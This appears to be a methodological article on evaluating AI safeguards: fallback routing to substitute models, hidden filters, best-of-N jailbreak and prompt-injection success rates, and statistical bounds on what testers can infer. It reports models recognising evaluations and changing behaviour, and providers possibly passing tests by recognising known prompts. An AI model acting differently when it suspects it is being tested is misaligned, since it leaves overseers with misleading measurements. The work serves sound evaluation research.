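| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | The benchmark's own evaluators | About 35% of tasks |
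| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions is therefore a poor guide to any particular test. Similarly, the hidden safeguard might never have affected a benchmark of legal questions but could have affected most of one about training large models.

Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published scores for Fable 5 using two methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it declined. It got 55.56% and ranked 94th when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, since one includes another model's answers and the other treats blocked questions as wrong. On the company's overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points.

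Agents' Last Exam instead separated the tasks by whether the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on the rerouted tasks was 17.6%. The 22.8% figure is the cleanest estimate of Fable 5's ability, but it covers only the tasks that the classifiers allowed.

Anthropic could measure how much the safeguards lowered performance because it could also run the network without them. On Terminal-Bench, the network scored 88.0% without the safeguards (Mythos 5) and 84.3% with them (Fable 5), while the older Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. An outsider who had only the Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scores might have concluded that the new network was barely better at coding than the old one.

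Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of this class, to help it detect new attacks, and promised not to train on the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its abstract reasoning puzzles private, declined to run its verified tests under that condition, so the public did not get an independent result.

A fallback can distort an attack success rate too. In the invented log, filters blocked 294 requests. Suppose the tester had switched on a fallback, another model had answered all of them, and the judge had flagged 20 of those answers. The deployed system's rate would rise from 8.6% (84 / 980) to 10.6% (104 / 980), though the requested model's answers hadn't changed. Software that didn't check which model answered would attribute all 104 flagged answers to the requested one.

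### Recording who answered

Evaluation tools have begun to account for refusals and rerouting. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, handles classifier refusals. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output and scores the task, typically as zero, so the result looks the same as a real failure. Testers can instead make a refusal raise an error. If they turn on fallbacks, Inspect logs the model requested, the model that answered and the number of switches in each task.

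Inspect also records the later turns that Anthropic's API sends straight to the substitute model. These turns are easy to miss because no model declined them and nothing in the text marks them. If a filter flags the third turn of a ten-turn attack, the remaining turns may test only the substitute.

A single answer can contain text from two models. According to Anthropic, if a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the substitute model continues from the text already sent. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the substitute starts again. A tester could therefore see the first half of the immobiliser instructions only when streaming.

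Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. UK AISI states that a response from a substitute model omits the category of the original refusal, but Anthropic's current documentation shows a field for it. Testers can check the raw response in their logs to see whether the category is included.

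### Answers with no marker

These records depend on the provider reporting the switch. Without a notice, users may not spot a substitution. One reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had asked Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper and got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The work was good, and the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

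A weakened answer is even harder to identify, because the named model did write it. The statistical tests for substituted models mostly use harmless prompts, which would not trigger a safeguard of this kind. A tester could look for unusually poor results on the restricted topic, but poor results on chip design, for example, may only mean that the model is bad at it.

Suppose the system returns instructions for defeating an immobiliser, and the fourth step is wrong. The model may not know the right step, its training may have taught it to be vague, or a hidden safeguard may have interfered. In all three cases the deployed system gave no working instructions on that attempt. But the error is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and the tester can't conclude that an attacker who avoids the safeguard would get the same mistake.

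### Treatment that depends on the account

Two customers can also get different safeguards for the same model. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. It has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on several models. OpenAI's safeguards also differ for customers it has approved for security work.

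A researcher with an approved account may find that a system answers almost every question about toxins, while an anonymous attacker gets no answers. Testing from a new account could instead understate what attackers can obtain if they have stolen an approved laboratory's login. The tester has to decide whose access the measured answer rate should describe. Comparing two accounts can reveal a difference in treatment, but not which account is treated like a typical user's.

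Providers can also use retained data to tell customers apart. Anthropic wants the 30-day records partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A red-team test produces the same pattern, so a provider could recognise the tester even if each prompt looked ordinary.

### When the provider knows the test

A provider that can recognise the test prompts can pass any test made of them. Suppose one system answers every request safely, and another answers safely only when the prompt is on a known list. If a tester sends only prompts from that list, both systems behave identically, so no analysis of the answers can tell them apart, even if the tester repeats the prompts.

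The result assumes that the provider recognises the test prompts before answering, that it can treat them differently from other requests, and that the tester sees only the answers. A provider with a filter and a router can easily treat them differently. The first assumption fails if the tester draws new prompts at random from the same population as ordinary requests and sends them in a way that doesn't reveal they are tests.

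Partial recognition also distorts the rate. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to a share *b* of ordinary attacks, but recognises a share *q* of the test prompts and answers those safely. If recognition is unrelated to how well a prompt works,

expected measured rate = (1 − *q*) × *b*

A measured failure rate of 2% is equally consistent with a system that fails 2% of the time and recognises none of the test prompts, one that fails 10% of the time and recognises 80% of them, and one that fails 40% of the time and recognises 95%. We can't tell from the answers alone which of these is right.

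All of this can happen without bad intent. A provider that trains on a public set of attack prompts, or fixes the examples in a bug report, will do better on those prompts than on others. Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, so the 99% figure applies to that technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops others. However, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards themselves and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

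A provider can keep every prompt sent to its API, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation was cautious. A tester who plans a second round should keep some prompts out of the first, and write new ones that the provider could not predict from the old.

### Models that notice they are being tested

The model may also recognise a test on its own, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In one of Anthropic's tests, a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the situation as "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be.

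Anthropic measured this awareness from patterns in the model's internal activity, with a tool that translates such activity into text, and by asking the model afterwards. All three methods gave high rates in the company's automated safety tests, although their results agreed only weakly. Scenarios built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion, while inherently strange ones, such as an attempt to buy nuclear material through a purchasing assistant, aroused more. Red-team prompts are often strange in the same way.

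To see whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with that awareness in 200 test scenarios. Suppressing one of these patterns made the model mention testing less often and misbehave more, for example by accepting authorisation it could not verify. The model's help with weapons stayed close to zero. But suppressing unrelated patterns had comparable or smaller effects on misbehaviour, so awareness may explain only part of the change.

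In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the link between remarks about testing and refusal in QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers. They found neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity changed when the reasoning mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at their usual values. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less, even in runs where it would not have mentioned one. The change in written remarks about testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. A model that mentions a test and then refuses is therefore not necessarily refusing because of the test.

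Awareness of being tested can also make a model more compliant. For some dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 with its refusal training removed. In one test, the model reasoned that the task looked like an evaluation and gave that as part of its justification for helping. Testers therefore can't assume they know whether awareness makes the measured rate too high or too low.

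An outside tester can't inspect the model's neurons and often can't read its full reasoning, but can still ask it afterwards whether it suspected a test. Anthropic asked the model at the end of each conversation to rate from 0 to 1 how likely the conversation was to be a synthetic test, and averaged three replies. The company warns that the question itself may prompt suspicion. A tester can also write each goal in two versions, one in the usual style of a benchmark and one modelled on a real customer's request. If the model refuses the benchmark version more often, it may have recognised the test, or the realistic version may have hidden the harmful purpose better.

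## What responses reveal about hidden thresholds and reward models

Suppose the tester has checked that no fallback or hidden safeguard affected the log, so that one model wrote all 686 text responses at full strength. The tester may still have questions about how the system is built, such as how strict the filter is, where its threshold lies or what the reward model favoured. Some of these cannot be answered from responses, however many the tester collects. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, and it is worth checking this before paying for more requests.

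### Different parts, same failure rate

Let *b* be the share of requests that the filter blocks, and *m* the share that the model would answer harmfully if every request reached it. If the filter's decisions are independent of the model's, then

system rate = (1 − *b*) × *m*

A system fails on 5% of requests if its filter blocks 50% and the model fails on 10% of the rest (0.5 × 10%), or if its filter blocks 90% and the model fails on 50% of the rest (0.1 × 50%). If the interface makes blocks look like refusals, a tester cannot tell these systems apart. A 5% system failure rate is consistent with any model failure rate *m* from 5%, with no filter, to 100%, with a filter that blocks 95% of requests.

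Real models and filters differ this much. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran known attacks on open and commercial models and separately tested whether six filters would catch them. One attack succeeded on 99% of goals against the open model Mistral-7B, but the filter Llama Guard caught essentially all of its attempts. Another succeeded on only 6% of goals against Llama 3.1, although OpenAI's moderation filter let 45% of its attempts through. If each model were combined with the filter named here, neither attack would succeed on more than 6% of goals, in the first case because of the filter and in the second mostly because of the model. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which attacked models without filters, probably overstated how well the attacks would work in practice.

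The filter and the model may also tend to fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which two safeguards fail together on the same inputs:

joint rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. For the filter that passes 50% of requests and the model that fails on 10%, the square root is 0.15. The system rate is therefore 5% if ρ is zero, 8% if ρ is 0.2 and 2% if ρ is −0.2. The tester can measure only the system rate, while *p*₁, *p*₂ and ρ are all unknown.

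Providers often layer safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, but whether this works has to be measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on two older open models. Wherever their data were precise enough to tell, the combined stack let more attacks through than the separately measured rates predicted, partly because some harmful requests are more likely than others to get an answer whatever the safeguard. In one test, the stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, when the separate rates predicted 60%.

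Status fields that reliably mark every block would give the tester *b*, but not *m*.

### A boundary without a number

A filter gives request *x* a score *f*(*x*) and blocks the request if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the filter's threshold. If a strictly increasing function *g*, such as squaring for positive numbers, is applied to both the scores and the threshold, the filter still blocks the same requests, because *g*(*f*(*x*)) ≥ *g*(*t*) exactly when *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The scores below are invented.

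| Request | Score, threshold 0.70 | Squared score, threshold 0.49 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| How an immobiliser works | 0.20 | 0.04 | Passes |
| How thieves defeat immobilisers, in general terms | 0.60 | 0.36 | Passes |
| Steps for defeating one on a particular car | 0.80 | 0.64 | Blocked |
| The same steps, with a stated plan to steal the car | 0.95 | 0.90 | Blocked |

No test of the system could show whether the threshold is 0.70 or 0.49. Even a tester who knew the scores were on the first scale could only place the threshold above 0.60 and no higher than 0.80. The responses support the claim that the system passed the first two requests and blocked the last two, but not that the threshold is "about 0.7" or that one provider's threshold is lower than another's.

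Lowering a filter's threshold can only add blocks, and raising it can only remove them. So if an update makes the system block some requests it used to pass and pass others it used to block, and the changes persist when the tester repeats the requests, the provider did more than move one threshold. If all the changes go in one direction, the provider may have moved the threshold or retrained the filter.

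### Many rewards, one model

The reward model is even further from view than the filter. In a common form of training, the developer raises the model's expected reward but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the model that does best under this objective:

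*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *p*_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and *r* is the reward. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the immobiliser question has only two possible answers, a refusal and a set of instructions. Dividing one probability by the other removes *Z*(*x*), and taking logarithms gives

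ln(odds of refusal) = ln(reference model's odds of refusal) + (*r*_refuse − *r*_instruct)/β

If the trained model refuses 90% of the time, its odds of refusal are 9 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward difference also depends on how often the reference model refused, which the tester doesn't know.

| Reference model's refusal rate | Reward difference divided by β | What the reward favoured |
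|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | Refusing |
| 90% | 0 | Neither |
| 99% | −2.4 | Giving the instructions |

The last row is plausible because the reference model has usually already been trained on example answers, which may include many refusals. The reward stage could then have made an overcautious model more willing to help.

The same holds for any number of possible answers. For any finite reward *r*′ and any penalty strength β′, a reference model proportional to *p*(*y*|*x*) × exp(−*r*′(*x*, *y*)/β′) gives exactly the observed probabilities when put into the formula. Responses therefore can't rule out any reward function when the reference model is unknown.

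Even if the reference model were known, β would still be unknown. A value of 2.2 in the table means a reward difference of 0.22 if β is 0.1, and of 2.2 if β is 1. Rafailov and colleagues also show that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal model. A reward model that took ten points off every answer to a question about weapons, including refusals, would therefore produce the same behaviour as an otherwise identical one that didn't.

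Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to reconstruct rewards from behaviour, have long known that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even when the behaviour is known exactly. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies such methods to language models, says that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward by comparing a trained model's responses with those of the model before training, but does not aim to recover the exact reward used. An outside tester of a closed model normally can't make this comparison, because they have only the trained model's responses.

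### Training that misses the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, and real training may stop far short of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed a case in which the starting model gave the best answer at least a sixth of the time. A basic training method then drove that answer's probability close to zero while the average reward kept rising. The method needed an enormous number of further steps to recover, with or without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is a mathematical worst case, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in commercial training. But it means that a model may rarely give the answer its reward model scores highest.

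Huang and colleagues show that periodically replacing the reference model with the newest version reduces the problem, and some developers do this. If each round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the reference model's output probabilities by exp(*r*/β), apart from normalisation. Five rounds would then multiply them by exp(5*r*/β), the same result as one round with the penalty β reduced to a fifth. Someone who sees only the final model can't tell whether it had five rounds or one round with the smaller penalty.

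There may not be a single reward model to recover. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developer's report on an open model, describes using fixed rules to score reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model with a separate grading guide for each prompt to score general tasks. In the same report, the best strength for the KL penalty varied by subject, and omitting the penalty sometimes helped in mathematics. OpenAI's scheme for GPT-5 multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a reward of 0.60 could come from a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 1.0, or from 0.75 and 0.8.

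A tester can report that a model refused 90% of the immobiliser requests, but would need evidence about the model's training to claim that its reward model gave low scores to answers to them.

### Matched harmless and borderline prompts

A tester who cannot see the threshold can still measure which test prompts the system blocks. The block rate on harmful prompts alone is not very informative, because a filter that blocks everything scores 100%. Xin and colleagues therefore paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a prompt about the history of bomb technology. The table shows how often the six filters flagged undisguised prompts of each kind.

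| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Matched harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general model used as a filter | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard has the highest detection rate but can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A tester who sent only harmful prompts would have ranked it first. The comparison may be unfair, because its designers built it to detect manipulated prompts.

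The pairs should include borderline requests as well as clearly harmless ones. A small change won't alter the result for prompts that score far from the threshold, but it may for those near it. The tester can choose borderline requests by topic and policy wording, without knowing their scores.

If the block rates on harmful and harmless prompts both rise, the provider may simply have lowered the threshold. If the rate on harmful prompts rises and the rate on harmless prompts falls, both by more than chance would explain, the cause can't be a change to a single threshold, because that would move both rates in the same direction. The filter may have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least for prompts like those tested.

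A block rate describes only the prompts it was measured on, so a test on one set of harmless prompts doesn't give a general rate of false alarms. On *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, Claude Fable 5 returned blank answers to six of 236 questions. But filters stopped almost all attempts by the closely related Claude Fable 5.1 to solve Eisner's logic puzzles, which are equally harmless.

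### Bounds for the blocked requests

In the invented log, the filter blocked 294 of 980 requests, and the judge flagged 84 of the responses to the rest. How many would the judge have flagged if the filter had blocked nothing?

The rate would be 84 / 980 = 8.6% if the model would have refused or safely answered every blocked request, and (84 + 294) / 980 = 38.6% if every blocked request would have produced a flagged answer. The log is consistent with any whole number of flagged answers from 84 to 378.

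The range is 30 percentage points wide because the filter blocked 30% of the requests. Sending ten times as many requests would not narrow the range if the proportions stayed the same. Economists call this kind of analysis partial identification, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) contrasts it with sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

These are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the blocked requests. They do assume that removing the filter would leave the model's other answers unchanged. Assumptions about the blocked requests can narrow the range:

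| Assumption about the 294 blocked requests | Judged failure rate with no filter |
|---|---:|
| None | 8.6% to 38.6% |
| They would fail no more often than the requests that passed | 8.6% to 12.2% |
| They would fail at least as often as the requests that passed | 12.2% to 38.6% |
| They would fail exactly as often | 12.2% |
| They would fail 10% to 30% of the time, as in a test of a similar open model | 11.6% to 17.6% |

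The last row is hypothetical and depends on how similar the open model is. The single figure of 12.2%, which looks the most precise, rests on the least plausible assumption, since a useful filter does not block requests at random. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds, so that readers can stop at the last one they accept.

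All these figures concern the judge's flags, and the judge makes mistakes. Adding more automated judges doesn't solve this by itself. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, then without outside information about those errors, the judges' labels are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Turning the range above into a range for real failures therefore requires responses that people have checked.

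### Do filters block what the model would refuse anyway?

Whether blocked requests would fail more or less often than the others is partly an empirical question. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this by sending 647 harmful requests to Gemma 4, an open model that can run without a filter. Karne sampled eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. Four text classifiers like those in commercial filters and three monitors that used the model's internal activity then scored the same requests. Karne set all seven to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

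Every monitor flagged a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. For the text classifiers, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large, depending on the classifier and the wording. The table gives the classifiers' results for the wording that stated the harmful aim plainly. The model answered 71 of these requests and refused 576. The last two columns are calculated from Karne's rates.

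| Text classifier | Flagged, of refused requests | Flagged, of answered requests | Model answers, of flagged requests | Model answers, of unflagged requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 9% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 9% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 6% | 25% |

With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, an outsider would see the model answer 32% of the requests that got through. The model would have answered only about 5% of the blocked requests. Without the filter, it answered 11% of all requests.

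Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Combining monitors helped little for the same reason. When a pair could flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, no pair in which either monitor could block a request did better than the best single monitor. Xin and colleagues found something similar under attack. The two Llama models in their study resisted most attacks, but the filters had more trouble detecting the attacks that succeeded against them.

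These results favour the second row of the table of assumptions, which would put the unfiltered rate in the invented log between 8.6% and 12.2%. But Karne's main results come from single requests in English to one model, with a replication on another. A provider could also train its filter specifically on requests that its model tends to answer, which would weaken or reverse the pattern.

The choice of row also depends on whether the filter checks the request or the answer. Karne's text classifiers check only the request. A filter that checks the answer should let a plain refusal through, so the responses it blocks probably include more harmful answers than the ones it passes. The third row is the more natural assumption for such a filter. If an interface reports a block without naming the stage, the tester can't be sure which row to use.

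### A filter with published thresholds

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) provides a case where we can check the bounds against the truth. Jev is a commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability, in this case the probability that a prompt is harmful. The researchers used it to filter prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They recorded Qwen's answer to every prompt without the filter, then worked out which prompts different thresholds would have blocked.

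With a threshold of 0.50, Jev blocked 698 of 720 prompts labelled harmful. The model answered 17 of the other 22 and refused five. An outsider with only these results could conclude only that, without the filter, the model would answer between 17 / 720 = 2.4% and (17 + 698) / 720 = 99.3% of the prompts. The true figure was 527 of 720, or 73.2%. The bounds are correct but too wide to be much use, because the filter blocked 97% of the prompts.

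Here the model would have answered most of the prompts the filter blocked, 510 of 698 (73%), compared with 17 of the 22 that passed (77%). The assumption that the model would answer blocked prompts no more often than those that passed therefore narrowly holds. It gives a range of 2.4% to 77.3%, which contains the true answer rate of 73.2% across all 720 prompts.

The assumption fails when we separate the two sources of prompts. For 200 unsafe prompts from the benchmark XSTest, the model would have answered 163 of the 181 that Jev blocked (90%), compared with 15 of the 19 that passed (79%). For 520 prompts from AdvBench, the shares were almost equal, at 347 of the 517 blocked and two of the three that passed. When the two sets are pooled, the share is lower for blocked prompts, because the model refused AdvBench prompts more often and these made up most of the blocked group but few of those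 that passed. With only 22 unblocked prompts, chance could explain the differences. But the reversal shows that an assumption can look right for a whole test and be wrong for one kind of prompt within it.

The published scores and thresholds show things that no outsider could infer from the blocks. At 0.50, Jev blocked both "What is suicide?" and a question about choking an opponent in judo. An outsider would see two identical blocks, but the first prompt scored 0.59 and the second 0.88, so raising the threshold to 0.60 would release only the first. With a score for every prompt, a tester can calculate the effect of any threshold without sending another request:

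| Rule | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Block at 0.765 or above | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Block at 0.51 or above | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Block at 0.50 or above | 2.4% | 10.8% |

The choice of prompts also affects what a tester can detect without seeing the scores. AdvBench prompts scored 0.98 on average, so Jev blocked nearly all of them over a wide range of thresholds. A tester who used only AdvBench would probably have missed a threshold change from 0.765 to 0.50. On the harmless XSTest prompts, many of which contain alarming words, the same change raised refusals from 4.0% to 10.8%.

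The records also show whether Jev or the model refused each prompt. At a threshold of 0.50, they list 27 refusals of harmless prompts, 24 by Jev and three by the model. The software that detected refusals counted one of those three by mistake, after misreading an answer about pineapples joining political parties.

Without the scores, the 0.50 threshold would not have shown which prompts were near the boundary. Even with both, the researchers had to run the model without the filter to learn how it would answer the blocked prompts. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe, so answering a harmful prompt did not always mean giving a harmful answer.

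A known threshold doesn't determine the error rate on new prompts either. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold that would limit refusals to 10% of harmless prompts. On the remaining prompts, the same threshold led to refusals of 14% of the harmless ones.

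## Estimating a rate from repeated attempts and from zero successes

The bounds for the invented log treated the judge's count of 84 flags from 980 requests as exact, but a second run of the same test would probably give a different count. The 8.6% rate is also a share of attempts, so it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can try again.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

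chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. The rate per attempt describes many people who each ask once, while the rate for an attempt budget of *K* describes one person who keeps trying. A test report has to give *K* along with the rate.

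Testers should also report whether they stopped after a success. Suppose attempts at one goal always succeed, attempts at another never do, and up to ten attempts are allowed for each. A tester who makes all 20 attempts records 10 successes, or 50%. One who moves on after the first success records 1 success in 11 attempts, or 9%.

### One answer against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) had given each a different number of attempts. On the open model Llama 2 13B, the original study reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

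Generation Exploitation keeps the prompt fixed and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The original researchers tried 49 combinations of settings, sampled eight answers with each, and used a scoring model to choose the most harmful of the 392. For GCG, they spent 500 steps refining a string to add to each prompt, then sampled one answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from its intermediate steps.

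They then checked whether the settings themselves made any difference by sampling 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under every combination. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every combination, except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, however, rose steadily with temperature, because successes became spread over more prompts. If 20 of the 100 prompts always succeeded and the rest never did, both rates would be 20%. If all 100 prompts instead succeeded a fifth of the time, the single-answer rate would still be 20%, but the best-of-49 rate would be practically 100%.

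Resending the same prompt was a strong attack on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model each of the 160 unaltered prompts from the comparison of 17 attack methods 50 times at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%.

The judges differed, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and some of those prompts were already harmless. Fifty answers also give a judge fifty chances to produce a false positive. Still, anyone who reports a new attack's best-of-*K* rate should show that it is higher than the rate from repeating the original prompt *K* times.

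### The Claude Opus 4.5 curve

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports such rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. In a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

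The news site VentureBeat labels the same figures as coding results, but later in the article attributes the 4.7% to Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which is the likelier source. In a later comparison, VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives results on that benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and coding results at 1 and 200. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for prompt injection.

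If every goal had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula would give about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The reported curve is much flatter. An attacker who learned from failures would do better on later attempts, so learning can't explain the shortfall. The natural explanation is that goals differ in difficulty. The easy ones fall early, and further attempts go to the hard ones. A calculation with just two kinds of goal comes close to all three figures:

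| Attempts | Reported | Every goal at 4.7% | 63% of goals at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The remaining 37% of goals may not be safe. If each attempt on them had a one-in-10,000 chance of success instead of zero, the figures up to 100 attempts would barely change, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have succeeded on about 86% of all goals instead of 63%. A single number can't describe the curve, and even three can't determine its final level.

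### Predicting a larger budget

Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. Randomly altering the letters of a request worked less often on the first attempt than adding text written by a specially trained model, but it was ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, altering letters had succeeded on 93% of the requests and adding text on 75%.

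A tester who has made *n* attempts at each goal can estimate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts without further assumptions. If one of five attempts at a goal succeeded, a random pair of those attempts includes the success 40% of the time, so the estimate for two attempts is 40%. Averaging these estimates over all goals gives the rate for the test.

Larger budgets need a model of how the goals differ. A common shortcut puts each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A goal that survived 100 attempts then counts as impossible forever, which makes the forecast too low. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the goals' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of unbroken goals then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α) as the number of attempts *N* grows, which gives

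predicted rate at *N* = 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose 60% of goals have been broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share would drop from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.3 ≈ 20%, so the forecast is that 80% would be broken.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6 at worst, while the shortcut was off by 12.04 on average. This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but the forecasts were of the successes counted by an automated judge, including responses it wrongly counted as successes.

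The beta assumption can also fail. A beta distribution that matches the first two figures for Opus 4.5 predicts about 85% at a hundred attempts, well above the reported 63%. Testers should therefore hold back some of their attempts and check the forecast against them before extrapolating.

### Repeated attempts are not independent evidence

Every measured rate needs an interval that allows for chance. A good choice for small rates is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For an observed rate *r* in *n* independent trials, its limits are

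[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For 84 flags in 980 requests, the interval is 7.0% to 10.5%.

That is too narrow for the invented log, because the formula treats the 980 requests as unrelated. They came from 200 prompts sent five times each, and a prompt that works once is likely to work again. Statisticians call such data clustered and measure the similarity by ρ, the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt. If ρ is 0.6, a prompt that has just worked has a 63% chance of working on the next attempt, compared with 8.6% for attempts in general.

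With *m* attempts per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the number of independent requests that would be equally informative. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 requests when ρ is 0.6.

| Prompts | Attempts per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent requests |
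|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 | 156 |
| 20 | 50 | 30.4 | 33 |

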